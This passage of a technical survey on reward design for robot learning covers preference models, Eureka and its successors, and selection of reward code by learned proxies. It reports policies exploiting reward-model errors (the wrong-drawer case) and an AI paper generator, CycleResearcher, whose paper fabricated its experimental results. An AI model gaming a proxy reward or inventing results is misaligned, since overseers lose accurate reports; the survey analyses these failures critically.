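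Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. In clip A, the car starts on a safe course, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so the total reward is 0. In clip B, the car starts out heading for a crash but only scrapes the wall, for a total of −1. Under the summed-reward model, there is a 73% chance that a person prefers A.

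The regret of clip A is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, because the driver gave up a safe position. The regret of clip B is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible. The regret model therefore predicts that people will almost always choose B. If they do, a system that assumes people compare summed rewards can attribute the choice only to what happens within the clips, and might assign a high reward to scraping a wall.

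When chance affects the outcome, the full definition compares each action's expected return with that of the best action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Regret also helps when adding a constant to every reward changes the best policy. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, so its best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons based on summed reward can't tell these two rewards apart when the clips are equally long, but comparisons based on regret can, because $V^*$ changes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward don't always do so.

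An experiment tested how people actually choose, using a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid, earning $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty volunteers learned the game and made 1,812 comparisons. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model's advantage is real but modest: on a typical comparison, it gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model.

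The policies trained on these comparisons also differed mainly when data were scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. But the team had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, and without them that model produced a policy worse than random.

The regret model is harder to use in robotics, because calculating $V^*$ means working out the best possible behaviour under a reward that is still changing. Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ using policies they had prepared in advance for the grid.

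Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people's choices fit the formula. Showing people each clip's regret or total reward worked well, but it requires knowing the reward the system is supposed to learn. Cao and colleagues gave the volunteers in their window-opening test similar help. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also worked well, but for one of the measures the effect disappeared when people had to apply the training to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant only in some settings.

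### Training towards the gaps

The feeding robot and the spinning arm both ended up doing things that the comparisons barely covered. Reinforcement learning makes this likely because the policy learns to maximise the reward model's output, which is the true reward plus some error. The policy tends to avoid behaviours that the model underrates and repeats those it overrates, so errors that average out to zero across the recordings do not average out in training. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* attributes the endless Pong rallies of the 2017 system to people having stopped giving feedback early, after which the reward model overestimated the reward in situations it had no feedback on.

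Robot recordings leave out a lot of bad behaviour because failures are expensive to collect and researchers often discard the ones they have. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this makes reward models give scores that are too high. They tested three models on robot videos from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites score the results of robot policies. They measured how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator.

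The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the team's own videos, two robot hands lift a lid and knock it into a bowl they were instructed to avoid. All three models gave the video high rewards.

The team then gave information about failures to one of the models, which uses GPT-5 to score videos. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference, but adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simplest tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the reward should change from moment to moment during a failure. The team had no labels for this, so they sampled ten reward sequences from the model for each pair of attempts and kept one that ranked the pair the same way the human evaluator had. Showing the model these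 sequences raised accuracy by about 10% on those tasks.

Tian and colleagues argue against having the reward model estimate its own uncertainty instead of collecting failures, because a model trained only on successes offers no way to measure how often it overrates failures. But their tests measure rankings rather than trained policies, so they don't show how much the inflated scores harm those policies.

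*RoboReward* (2026), the paper that introduced the model of that name, suggests that accuracy on recordings matters for training. It compares 22 models on a benchmark with labels checked by people, and finds that improvements in accuracy led to better policies in simulation and on real robots. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, show how a policy can get better and worse at the same time. In their main task, a robot has to open the middle of several drawers, and they count separately the failures in which it opens the upper drawer instead. They started from a partly trained policy and continued its training in simulation with different rewards, then ran the resulting policies on a physical Franka arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each result:

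| Reward used in training | Success (simulation) | Wrong drawer (simulation) | Success (robot) | Wrong drawer (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on redrawn video | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

With Robometer's reward, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points in simulation, and so did wrong-drawer failures. Someone tracking only the success rate would have thought training was going well. Training on RoboReward's scores had the same effect.

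Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good beforehand. On the starting policy's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. These were only about a sixth of all failures, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

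$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts are successes that score 0.8, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the other 69% get almost nowhere and score 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula multiplies these shares by 4.95, 4.06 and 1.22. After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, successes rise to 37% and wrong-drawer failures to 25%, while the other failures fall to 37%. The reward model correctly scores successes highest, and the wrong-drawer failures still increase because they score far above most of what they replace.

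Researchers can therefore check for the problem before training by looking at how the reward model scores the starting policy's attempts. The team tested this on a task in which the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a similar one. They predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

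Robometer gave this kind of failure too high a score even though its training data included many failed attempts. Luo and colleagues correct for this without new labels. They redraw each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention in its original position, and Robometer scores the redrawn version. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the redrawn video shows that drawer unmoved, so the apparent progress disappears. This brought wrong-drawer failures close to the level reached with the true reward. Redrawing is straightforward in a simulator, which stores the position of every object, but it would be much harder with video from a real camera.

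## Eureka: reward code chosen by a known task score

When a learned reward model is wrong, an engineer can't easily find or correct the mistake in the network's weights. Reward code is easier to inspect, but someone has to choose among the versions that a language model writes. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues chose by training a policy under every version and comparing the policies on the benchmark score $F$. Many later systems build on this method.

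### How the search works

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and an extract from the simulator's source code. A script picks out the part that defines what the robot observes and leaves out any existing reward. The instructions are the same for every task. GPT-4 may use only variables that exist in the simulator, and its code must return each reward term separately as well as the total. The search then runs as follows:

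1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
2. The system trains one policy under each function that runs without errors.
3. It scores the policies with $F$ and picks the best reward function of the round.
4. It sends GPT-4 that function, together with the values of $F$ and of every reward term at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle continues for five rounds in total.

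Some of the code crashed, but on every task at least one of the first 16 functions ran. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task, so a task could take up to 400 training runs. This was feasible because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

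Ma and colleagues call the statistics in step 4 "reward reflection". In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and the best reward from the second round added an exponential of its speed to an exponential of its torso height. During training, the speed term rose from 1 to about 200 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4's standard instructions are to rescale terms that are much larger than the others, and to rescale, rewrite or drop terms that barely change. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which reduces a speed term of 200 to about 3. It also added a penalty for large actions. The benchmark score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

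The score $F$ alone would not have revealed the imbalance. When the team sent back only $F$, the average result on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and results fell most on the harder tasks.

GPT-4's explanations of its own code are less reliable. In another task, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For a speed $\omega$ above 5, the code subtracts

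$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so the code hardly penalises fast spinning. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though this may be luck, because each candidate gets only one training run during the search. Eureka selects code by its results, so it can choose a reward that doesn't work as its comments describe.

GPT-4 could also write more rewards without any feedback, which is called open-loop sampling. Ma and colleagues compared 32 first attempts with two rounds of 16 with feedback in between, and the two rounds produced better rewards on both groups of tasks. The comparison covers only the first use of feedback, so we can't conclude from it that all five rounds are worth running.

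### The comparison with expert rewards

The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks come with Isaac Gym and include walking, flying and opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, in which a pair of robot hands must, for example, throw and catch objects or unscrew a bottle cap.

According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% figure appears to count ties as wins. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the reference reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

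The 52% is an average of normalised scores:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{expert}} - F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training on the benchmark score alone. A normalised score of 1 means Eureka did as well as the reference reward. If training on the benchmark score alone succeeds 10% of the time, the reference reward 60% and Eureka 80%, the normalised score is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, a 40% improvement on the reference reward's gain.

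The score becomes very large when the reference reward barely improves on direct training. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the upper limit, a score of 11.98 on one task would add another 31 percentage points to the average improvement over 29 tasks. The lower limit favours Eureka because a result worse than direct training counts as zero.

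The reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the reference rewards, and they tuned the learning algorithm's settings to make those rewards work well. Ma and colleagues used the same settings for Eureka without changes, so the settings favoured the reference rewards.

Eureka had a different advantage, since it could try up to 400 rewards per task and select them with the same score that decided the comparison. The team reports the best of the five searches, but they retrained the policies five times under each final reward, which removes some of the luck from the selection. Nobody knows how many versions the experts tried, although one of their reward functions contains several disabled blocks of code, which suggests repeated revisions. On average, Eureka's best rewards were worse than the experts' after one round and became better only in later rounds, so the result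 is evidence for GPT-4 combined with a large search rather than for GPT-4's first drafts.

Some of the reference rewards were also poor. In one task, robot hands have to hold a kettle and a bucket and bring the spout to the bucket. The experts' reward subtracted about 1.3 per step in a typical run for the distance between the fingers and the two handles, and added at most 0.5 for bringing the spout to the bucket. When the team started Eureka from this reward, GPT-4 kept the same measurements but changed their weights. The new reward subtracted about 0.3 for the same finger distances and added up to 5 for bringing the spout to the bucket, and the success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

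Starting Eureka from the experts' reward code gave better results than either the experts' code or Eureka alone on every task where the team tried it. The team suggests that experts generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If so, a language model would be most useful for editing rewards that people have written.

Eureka's best rewards often had little in common with the experts'. For the cabinet, the reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the reference reward over the states the robot visited in training. Its main term is $e^{20d}$, where $d$ is how far the drawer is open. That term is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 at $d = 0.1$ and about 2,400 at $d = 0.39$, where the task counts as solved. The terms for approaching and grasping the handle each give at most 1. Someone choosing candidates by their agreement with the reference reward would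 have rejected this one.

An earlier method, L2R, limits the language model to filling in templates and calling reward terms that an engineer has written. Ma and colleagues built these terms from parts of the experts' rewards where possible, but L2R still did much worse than Eureka on the complex tasks. One of its rewards for the kettle task led to 7% success. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen, which they describe as a first. The policy learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then practised the spinning sequence. Without the first stage, it never completed a cycle.

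### Revising rewards with written comments

For the running humanoid, $F$ measures only forward speed, so a policy can score well with an ugly or unstable gait. Ma and colleagues ran a small experiment in which GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's written comments on the resulting behaviour replaced the automatic statistics.

The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. After a person commented on this, the second waddled like a duck with its torso close to the ground, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward penalised uneven use of the legs but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso. The person asked for that penalty back, and the fifth reward was the final one.

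Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this policy and one of Eureka's best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran a little more slowly. The experiment covers one task and one pair of videos, so it provides little evidence of how often the method works. Writing the comments was meant to require no technical knowledge, but the person could notice the missing penalty only by reading the code or GPT-4's summary of it.

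Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues released a month before Eureka, regularly uses written feedback. An expert describes the simulator to GPT-4 in a compact outline of Python classes rather than providing the raw source code. The outline lists the robot's parts, the objects and the available measurements, with their types and short comments. GPT-4 also gets a list of useful mathematical functions and, in some tests, an existing reward for the most similar task in a library. The system runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4, a step that cut the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero.

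Text2Reward doesn't use $F$ to search through batches of candidates. Its rewards matched or beat the experts' on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, judged by success rate and speed of learning, and did better on at least one of these measures on four tasks. As with Eureka, the team had tuned the learning algorithm for the experts' rewards. GPT-4 can therefore write good rewards for some tasks without a search, though most of these tasks involve a single arm and are simpler than Eureka's two-handed ones.

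After each training run, a user watches videos of the policy and describes what is wrong. In one test, a four-legged robot was meant to lie down but ended up the wrong way round. One sentence about which way its torso should face corrected this. In a harder test, a robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example reward from another task. Without the example, its first reward was worse and the comments helped less.

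Comments can therefore refine a reasonable reward, but they can't always fix a bad one. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves, but they knew far more about how such systems fail than an ordinary user would.

### The need for a trusted score

Eureka's automatic search works only if someone has already written a reliable $F$. This was easy for Eureka's 29 tasks, and nearly every $F$ fits on one line of code. For example, the cabinet counts as open when the drawer position exceeds 0.39. Eureka is good at the useful work of turning a simple test like this into a reward that a robot can learn from.

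Success is often hard to define, though. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) make this their main objection to Eureka in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. They argue that Eureka automates improving a reward, but a person still has to define good performance. Ma and colleagues accept this limitation in the Eureka paper and give running with a stable gait as an example of a behaviour that is hard to express mathematically.

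Two of the Dexterity tasks show how much Eureka depends on the score. The benchmark swaps the written descriptions of DoorCloseInward and DoorOpenInward, so the first describes opening a closed door and the second describes closing an open one. GPT-4 received these descriptions word for word. The success tests follow the task names, so a reward that followed the descriptions would train the wrong behaviour and score badly. The search can recover from such a mistake if $F$ is correct, but nothing later in the search will correct an error in $F$ itself.

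Cardenoso and Caarls propose LEARN-Opt, in which a language model writes the performance measures as well as the rewards. The system starts from a description of the robot and the goal, trains policies under the candidate rewards, and ranks the results with its own measures. They report that it performs as well as or better than Eureka with less prior information. They also find that the average candidate fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one.

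This removes the human-written score, but a model that misunderstands the goal may make the same mistake in both the reward and the measure, and a bad policy would then score well. If a language model had written the measure for the door tasks from the descriptions alone, it could easily have rewarded opening the door that was supposed to be closed. Researchers can check how often this happens only on tasks that have an independent measure of success.

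### Eureka's successors in 2026

Two systems from the second half of 2026 improve Eureka's search but keep the trusted score. Both address a weakness in Eureka, which bases each round on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Eureka returns the best reward from all rounds, but a bad round can still send the search in a worse direction.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits rewards into reusable parts, such as a term for grasping or a term for balance. The system stores these parts in a pool, and each new reward is a weighted sum of some of them. If every new version scores too far below the best so far, the system returns to the previous pool. The system uses the benchmark score to choose which versions to keep. The score also helps set the weights, because the system gives more credit to parts whose values rose with it during training.

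Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka on 17 tasks, using the same language model and about 80 training runs for each method. On the seven tasks they class as locomotion, the average normalised score was 3.29 for MLREF and 2.14 for Eureka. On the ten manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 71% for MLREF and 66% for Eureka.

MLREF leads overall because it won by large margins on a few tasks, but Eureka had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks, including seven of the ten manipulation tasks. Success rose from 40% with Eureka to nearly 100% with MLREF on the cabinet and from 57% to 93% on lifting a pot, but fell from 71% to 48% on putting an object in a bucket. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and results differed widely between runs, so some of these gaps may be chance.

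In Liu and colleagues' tests on three tasks, the choice of language model affected performance more than the pool did. Removing the pool reduced average performance to 73% of the full system's, while replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced it to 41%.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far, judged by a task-specific score or the success rate. It gives the language model three sets of instructions: one for writing unusual new rewards, one for cautiously improving the current best, and one for combining two good rewards. The search favours new ideas in early rounds and refinement in later ones.

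Chang and colleagues reran Eureka with the same language model and the same budget of five rounds of 16. The table gives normalised scores calculated from their results on six Isaac Gym tasks, where 1 equals the reference reward:

| Task | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged running (Ant) | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Following a target velocity (Anymal) | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Hovering (Quadcopter) | 1.19 | 1.27 |
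| Turning an object (Allegro Hand) | 1.70 | 2.07 |
| Opening a cabinet (Franka) | 3.10 | 8.13 |
| Turning an object (Shadow Hand) | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Average | 1.46 | 2.49 |

R2E did better than Eureka on every task, but the cabinet task accounts for about four fifths of the difference between their averages. With the reference reward, the robot opened the cabinet only 12% of the time, so R2E's 100% success rate gives it a score above 8. With Ma and colleagues' limit of 3 per task, R2E's lead would be much smaller, with an average of 1.64 compared with 1.44 for Eureka.

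The rerun also weakens the original claim about expert rewards. Eureka clearly fell short of the reference reward on the Shadow Hand and roughly tied with it on Anymal and Ant. Its results depend heavily on the set-up. Its average score on the Shadow Hand was 4.9 in Chang and colleagues' tests and 17.1 in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a different language model. Scores from separate papers therefore don't show whether MLREF or R2E is better. Yu and colleagues also reran Eureka for their work on ICPL, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reran it for its comparison under equal conditions.

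R2E kept improving as it tried more rewards. On a task where two robot hands take the cap off a pen, the success rate was 39% after one round of 16 candidates, 90% after five such rounds, and 95% after five rounds of 24. $F$ scores every candidate, so a person replacing it would have to judge 80 or 120 policies per task.

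## Choosing reward code with a learned proxy: the Code2Reward pipeline

When nobody can write a reliable $F$, a reward model trained on human comparisons could score those 80 or 120 policies instead. *Code2Reward* describes this design, but a language model wrote the paper and made up its results, including the claim that the design matches or beats expert rewards on 14 tasks. The case for the design therefore rests on arithmetic and experiments with related systems.

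### How the pipeline works

1. People compare pairs of recorded robot trajectories.
2. A reward model trains on their answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. A language model writes $K$ candidate rewards from a description of the task and the simulator.
4. The system trains one policy under each candidate.
5. Each policy runs for several episodes, and the reward model scores the trajectories.
6. The system keeps the candidate whose policy has the highest average score.

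If $\hat G$ is the reward model's score for a trajectory and $\tau_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th of $n$ trajectories from the policy trained under candidate $k$, the system keeps

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat G(\tau_{k,i})$$

This is the reward design problem with $\hat G$ in place of $F$ and $K$ programs in place of the whole set $\mathcal{R}$. The policies learn from the code, which an engineer can read, and the reward model only ranks the finished policies. The pipeline therefore needs all $K$ training runs, as Eureka does, whereas the filter that Ma and colleagues use in Gran Turismo applies comparisons before training and can save runs.

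The pipeline doesn't obviously save human effort. A person could find the best of eight policies in a knockout tournament with seven comparisons, and the best of 80 with 79. Making each comparison three times to guard against mistakes would bring the totals to 21 and 237. The 2017 system needed 700 comparisons per robot task to train its reward model, and SURF needed 400 on a window-opening task. ICPL has a person judge the policies directly.

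A reward model makes more sense if the comparisons already exist or if several searches can share the model. It also lets a search run overnight without a person judging each round.

### How much a noisy judge can gain

Suppose the eight candidates produce policies whose true quality $q$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model gives each policy a score of $q + e$, where the error $e$ has the same distribution as $q$ and is independent of it.

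The variances add, so the reported scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.01. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.01, compared with 1.42 if the judge were perfect.

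Suppose the eight policies succeed 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A random pick would succeed 50% of the time, the reward model's pick about 60%, and the best policy about 64%. But the reward model's score for its pick, converted to the same scale, would correspond to a 70% success rate. The score is useful for choosing a policy, but it overestimates how well that policy performs.

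More candidates help, but the overestimate grows too:

| Candidates | Expected true quality of the pick | Expected proxy score of the pick | Expected true quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 2.51 |

For other levels of error, the expected true quality of the pick is the perfect judge's figure multiplied by the correlation $\rho$ between reported score and true quality. Here $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Researchers more often report how many pairs a model ranks correctly. Under the same assumptions, that share is

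$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to ranking 75% of pairs correctly. Tian and colleagues' three models came close to this on picking and placing (72% to 77%) but not on tool use (52% to 62%). With eight candidates, the expected gain would be about 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations for picking and placing but only 0.1 to 0.5 for tool use. In the example above, the gain for tool use would be one to five percentage points and would require eight training runs. These estimates are rough because the models ranked single attempts, whereas the pipeline compares averages over several.

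Averaging over more episodes reduces the effect of luck, such as an easy starting position for the cube, but it doesn't remove an error that the reward model makes in every episode.

The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ, because even an accurate proxy can gain little by choosing among eight near-copies of one program. If the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality is 0.5 instead of 1 and the proxy's error stays the same, the expected gain falls from 1.01 to 0.32.

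### Why choosing is safer than training

The feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments shows how choosing with a reward model differs from training on it. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth, so a policy trained on it pushes the spoon as far as the arm can reach, perhaps 40 centimetres too far.

Now suppose a language model writes eight programs that are meant to bring the spoon to the mouth. The resulting policies stop at −6, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 centimetres, where negative numbers mean positions in front of the mouth. The faulty reward model picks the last policy, which overshoots by 3 centimetres. This is slightly worse than a random pick, which would miss by 2.5 centimetres on average, but far better than missing by 40 centimetres.

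None of the eight policies was trained with the reward model, which limits the damage its errors can do. A policy could exploit those errors only by accident, and the final choice can't be worse than the worst of the eight.

Under the normal model, even a reward model whose scores were pure error would overrate its pick by only 1.42 standard deviations on average. The pick would be no better than a random one, but it would usually still come from a program written to solve the task.

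This protection weakens if the system sends the reward model's scores back to the language model after every round, as Eureka does with $F$. The language model keeps and extends whatever scored well, so later programs can start to exploit the reward model's errors. The search is still much coarser than reinforcement learning, but the candidates' errors are no longer accidental.

### When the choice still goes wrong

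Real errors may not follow a normal distribution. Suppose one program in ten leads to behaviour that the reward model overrates as badly as Tien and colleagues' model overrated the spinning arm. The chance that at least one of eight candidates leads to such behaviour is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, and the pipeline will probably choose that candidate. With 80 candidates, the chance is over 99.9%, so in this case a larger search makes the result worse.

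Selection also can't correct a fault that all the candidates share. If every policy shakes violently and the reward model doesn't penalize the shaking, the error adds about the same amount to every score, so the ranking stays the same and the selected policy will shake too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a similar example from walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. The score came from an expert's code rather than a learned model, but choosing among those nine could not have produced a natural gait by any method.

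The candidates are likely to share faults, since they come from one language model given one description of the task. If the description doesn't mention that the robot should move gently, perhaps none of the eight programs will penalise force.

The reward model may also have to score behaviour that its training data doesn't cover. This is especially likely when the comparisons are collected before any candidate exists, because the people making them never see what the trained policies do. People can compare some of the trained policies to check whether the reward model ranks them the same way. But if they compare all the policies, they can choose the best one without the reward model.

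### A paper without experiments

*Code2Reward* lists CycleResearcher as its author, and every page carries the line "This paper was generated by CycleResearcher". In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the system as a set of language models trained to write machine-learning papers, using 12,696 papers accepted at major conferences. A model receives a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining the next part of a paper and writing it.

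The models don't run experiments. Weng and colleagues explain that, to speed up training, they required the experimental results in the system's papers to be fabricated. On the project's web page, they warn users that these results are "entirely fictional". They envisage other programs eventually running the experiments.

So *Code2Reward* reports no experiment. Nobody trained the 14 sets of policies, and we have no reason to believe anyone made the 1,000 comparisons per task that the text mentions. No evidence supports the paper's claim to match or beat expert rewards. The pipeline is an untested proposal, though not necessarily a bad idea.

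Even without the notice on each page, the tables show signs of this. In the main table, the scores for policies trained with expert rewards fall by exactly 0.01 per row from the fourth task to the last, from 0.99 for filling a container to 0.89 for crawling. Real scores for tasks as different as hammering, turning a tap and jumping wouldn't fall in even steps in the order the tasks are listed.

Two other columns are identical on all 14 tasks, and both match the expert column on 12. One is supposed to show the results when GPT-4 Turbo writes the rewards with less randomness in its output, and the other when a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes them. The scores for the paper's own method are also 0.01 higher on nine tasks in the table comparing it with Eureka and Text2Reward than in the table comparing it with experts.

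The text doesn't agree with the tables, or with itself:

- It claims a higher score than the experts on 11 of 14 tasks, but the table shows a higher score on all 14.
- It calls a proprietary language model necessary for good performance, then reports that the small open model does comparably well.
- It describes the reward model as independent of the task, but trains it on separate comparisons for each task.
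- It says that the scores are average returns. Returns under two different reward functions aren't comparable, and the text doesn't say which function produced them.

The document also has question marks in place of figure and section numbers, and the figures are missing. The word "assistant" appears alone just before the section on experiments, and looks like a leftover label marking the language model's turn in a chat. The text never gives the value of $K$, the number of candidates, which anyone repeating the work would need.

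The method has a more serious problem than never having been run. All the trajectories that people compare come from randomly initialised policies, which the text argues makes them diverse. But an untrained arm almost never picks up a cube, let alone stacks one on another, so people would have almost no chance to show that they prefer a finished stack to a near miss. The reward model would have to choose among trained policies based on differences like this.

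The 2017 system guards against this by continuing to collect human comparisons, and PEBBLE does so by exploring early, but the method described here does neither. If the reward model's scores are nearly unrelated to quality among trained policies, $\rho$ is close to zero. Choosing among eight candidates is then little better than picking one at random, and Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate fails.

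*Code2Reward* also uses the reward model to produce trajectories that maximise the model's score, and treats them as targets for the candidate rewards. This undermines the design, because optimising behaviour against the reward model brings back the problem that selection was supposed to limit. The paper doesn't explain how the candidates use these targets, but if the targets influence the code, the candidates could all share the reward model's errors.

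### Papers chosen by a reviewer model

The robot results are invented, but Weng and colleagues ran real tests of their paper-writing system, and one shows what can happen when a learned model chooses among candidates. That model, CycleReviewer, is a language model trained on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It scores papers from 1 to 10.

CycleReviewer predicted the scores of unseen human-written papers with an average error of 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for an individual human reviewer. The team measured both errors against the average score from a paper's other reviewers, since nobody knows a paper's true quality.

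They then used CycleReviewer to choose among papers from CycleResearcher. A single paper scored 5.36 on average. When CycleResearcher wrote 100 papers and the best was kept, the average score rose to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers that conferences had accepted. Three experienced human reviewers each read ten of these selected papers under the conference's guidelines and gave them an average score of 4.8. Human reviewers had given an average of about 5.5 to all the ICLR submissions in the comparison and 6.4 to the accepted ones.

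The reviewer model therefore rated the chosen papers above accepted work, while people rated them below the average submission. This resembles the gap between proxy score and true quality in the arithmetic, but selection may have caused only part of it. CycleReviewer's scores had also helped train CycleResearcher, which may have learned to write papers that CycleReviewer overrates even before selection. The experts didn't score unselected papers, so we don't know how much, if at all, choosing among 100 improved real quality. The three experts may also have been stricter than the conference's reviewers.

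The papers also differed from the human-written ICLR papers in CycleReviewer's training data, because CycleResearcher's papers contain invented results. A judge that works only from the text can't detect whether an experiment took place. Similarly, a reward model that scores robot videos can't measure how hard a gripper is squeezing.

### The closest real experiments

Literature searches in October 2026 found no real study of the full pipeline, in which a reward model trained on human comparisons chooses among reward functions written by a language model. Such a study may exist, but the better-known systems choose in other ways. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes methods that rank candidates by benchmark score, by a vision-language model's rating, or by direct preferences from people or vision-language models.

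The closest work is by Cao and colleagues, whose residual reward models add a learned correction to reward code written by GPT-5. But they freeze that code before collecting any comparisons, so they don't use the reward model to choose it.

Their results suggest that reward code can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the standard set-up, a simulated teacher answers 50 questions every 5,000 training steps, for a total of 5,000 questions. When the team cut this to five questions at a time, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. The success rate stayed at 85% or above with GPT-5's code or a simple hand-written formula as the starting point.

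But the policy in this system trains on the correction as well as the code, so it can exploit errors in both. The design limits the damage, because the correction can change the reward by at most 1 per step and the system rescales the code's output to a standard deviation of about 1. A persistent error of that size could still change which behaviour gets the most reward. The test with five volunteers used a hand-written formula, and the experiments with GPT-5's code used a simulated teacher, so even this study didn't combine a language model's reward code with human answers.

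*CLIFT* (2026) uses human preferences to choose among a model's proposals, but the proposals are sequences of reward values for recorded videos, not reward code.

The pipeline would be fairly easy to test directly on tasks where $F$ already exists. Researchers could hide $F$, collect human comparisons that include partly trained policies, and use the reward model to choose among the candidates. They could then use $F$ to compare the chosen candidate with the best and the average ones, which would show how much of the possible gain the pipeline achieved. Training one more policy directly on the same reward model would show whether using the model to choose is safer than training on it.

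## REvolve: reward code ranked by human votes

People can also rank trained policies directly, with no reward model in between. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used such rankings to search for reward code. They chose driving a simulated car through a city as their main task because people recognise good driving more easily than they can define it. As in Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions per round and the system trains a policy under each one. REvolve differs from Eureka in how it picks the best functions and what it does with the rest.

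### Breeding reward functions

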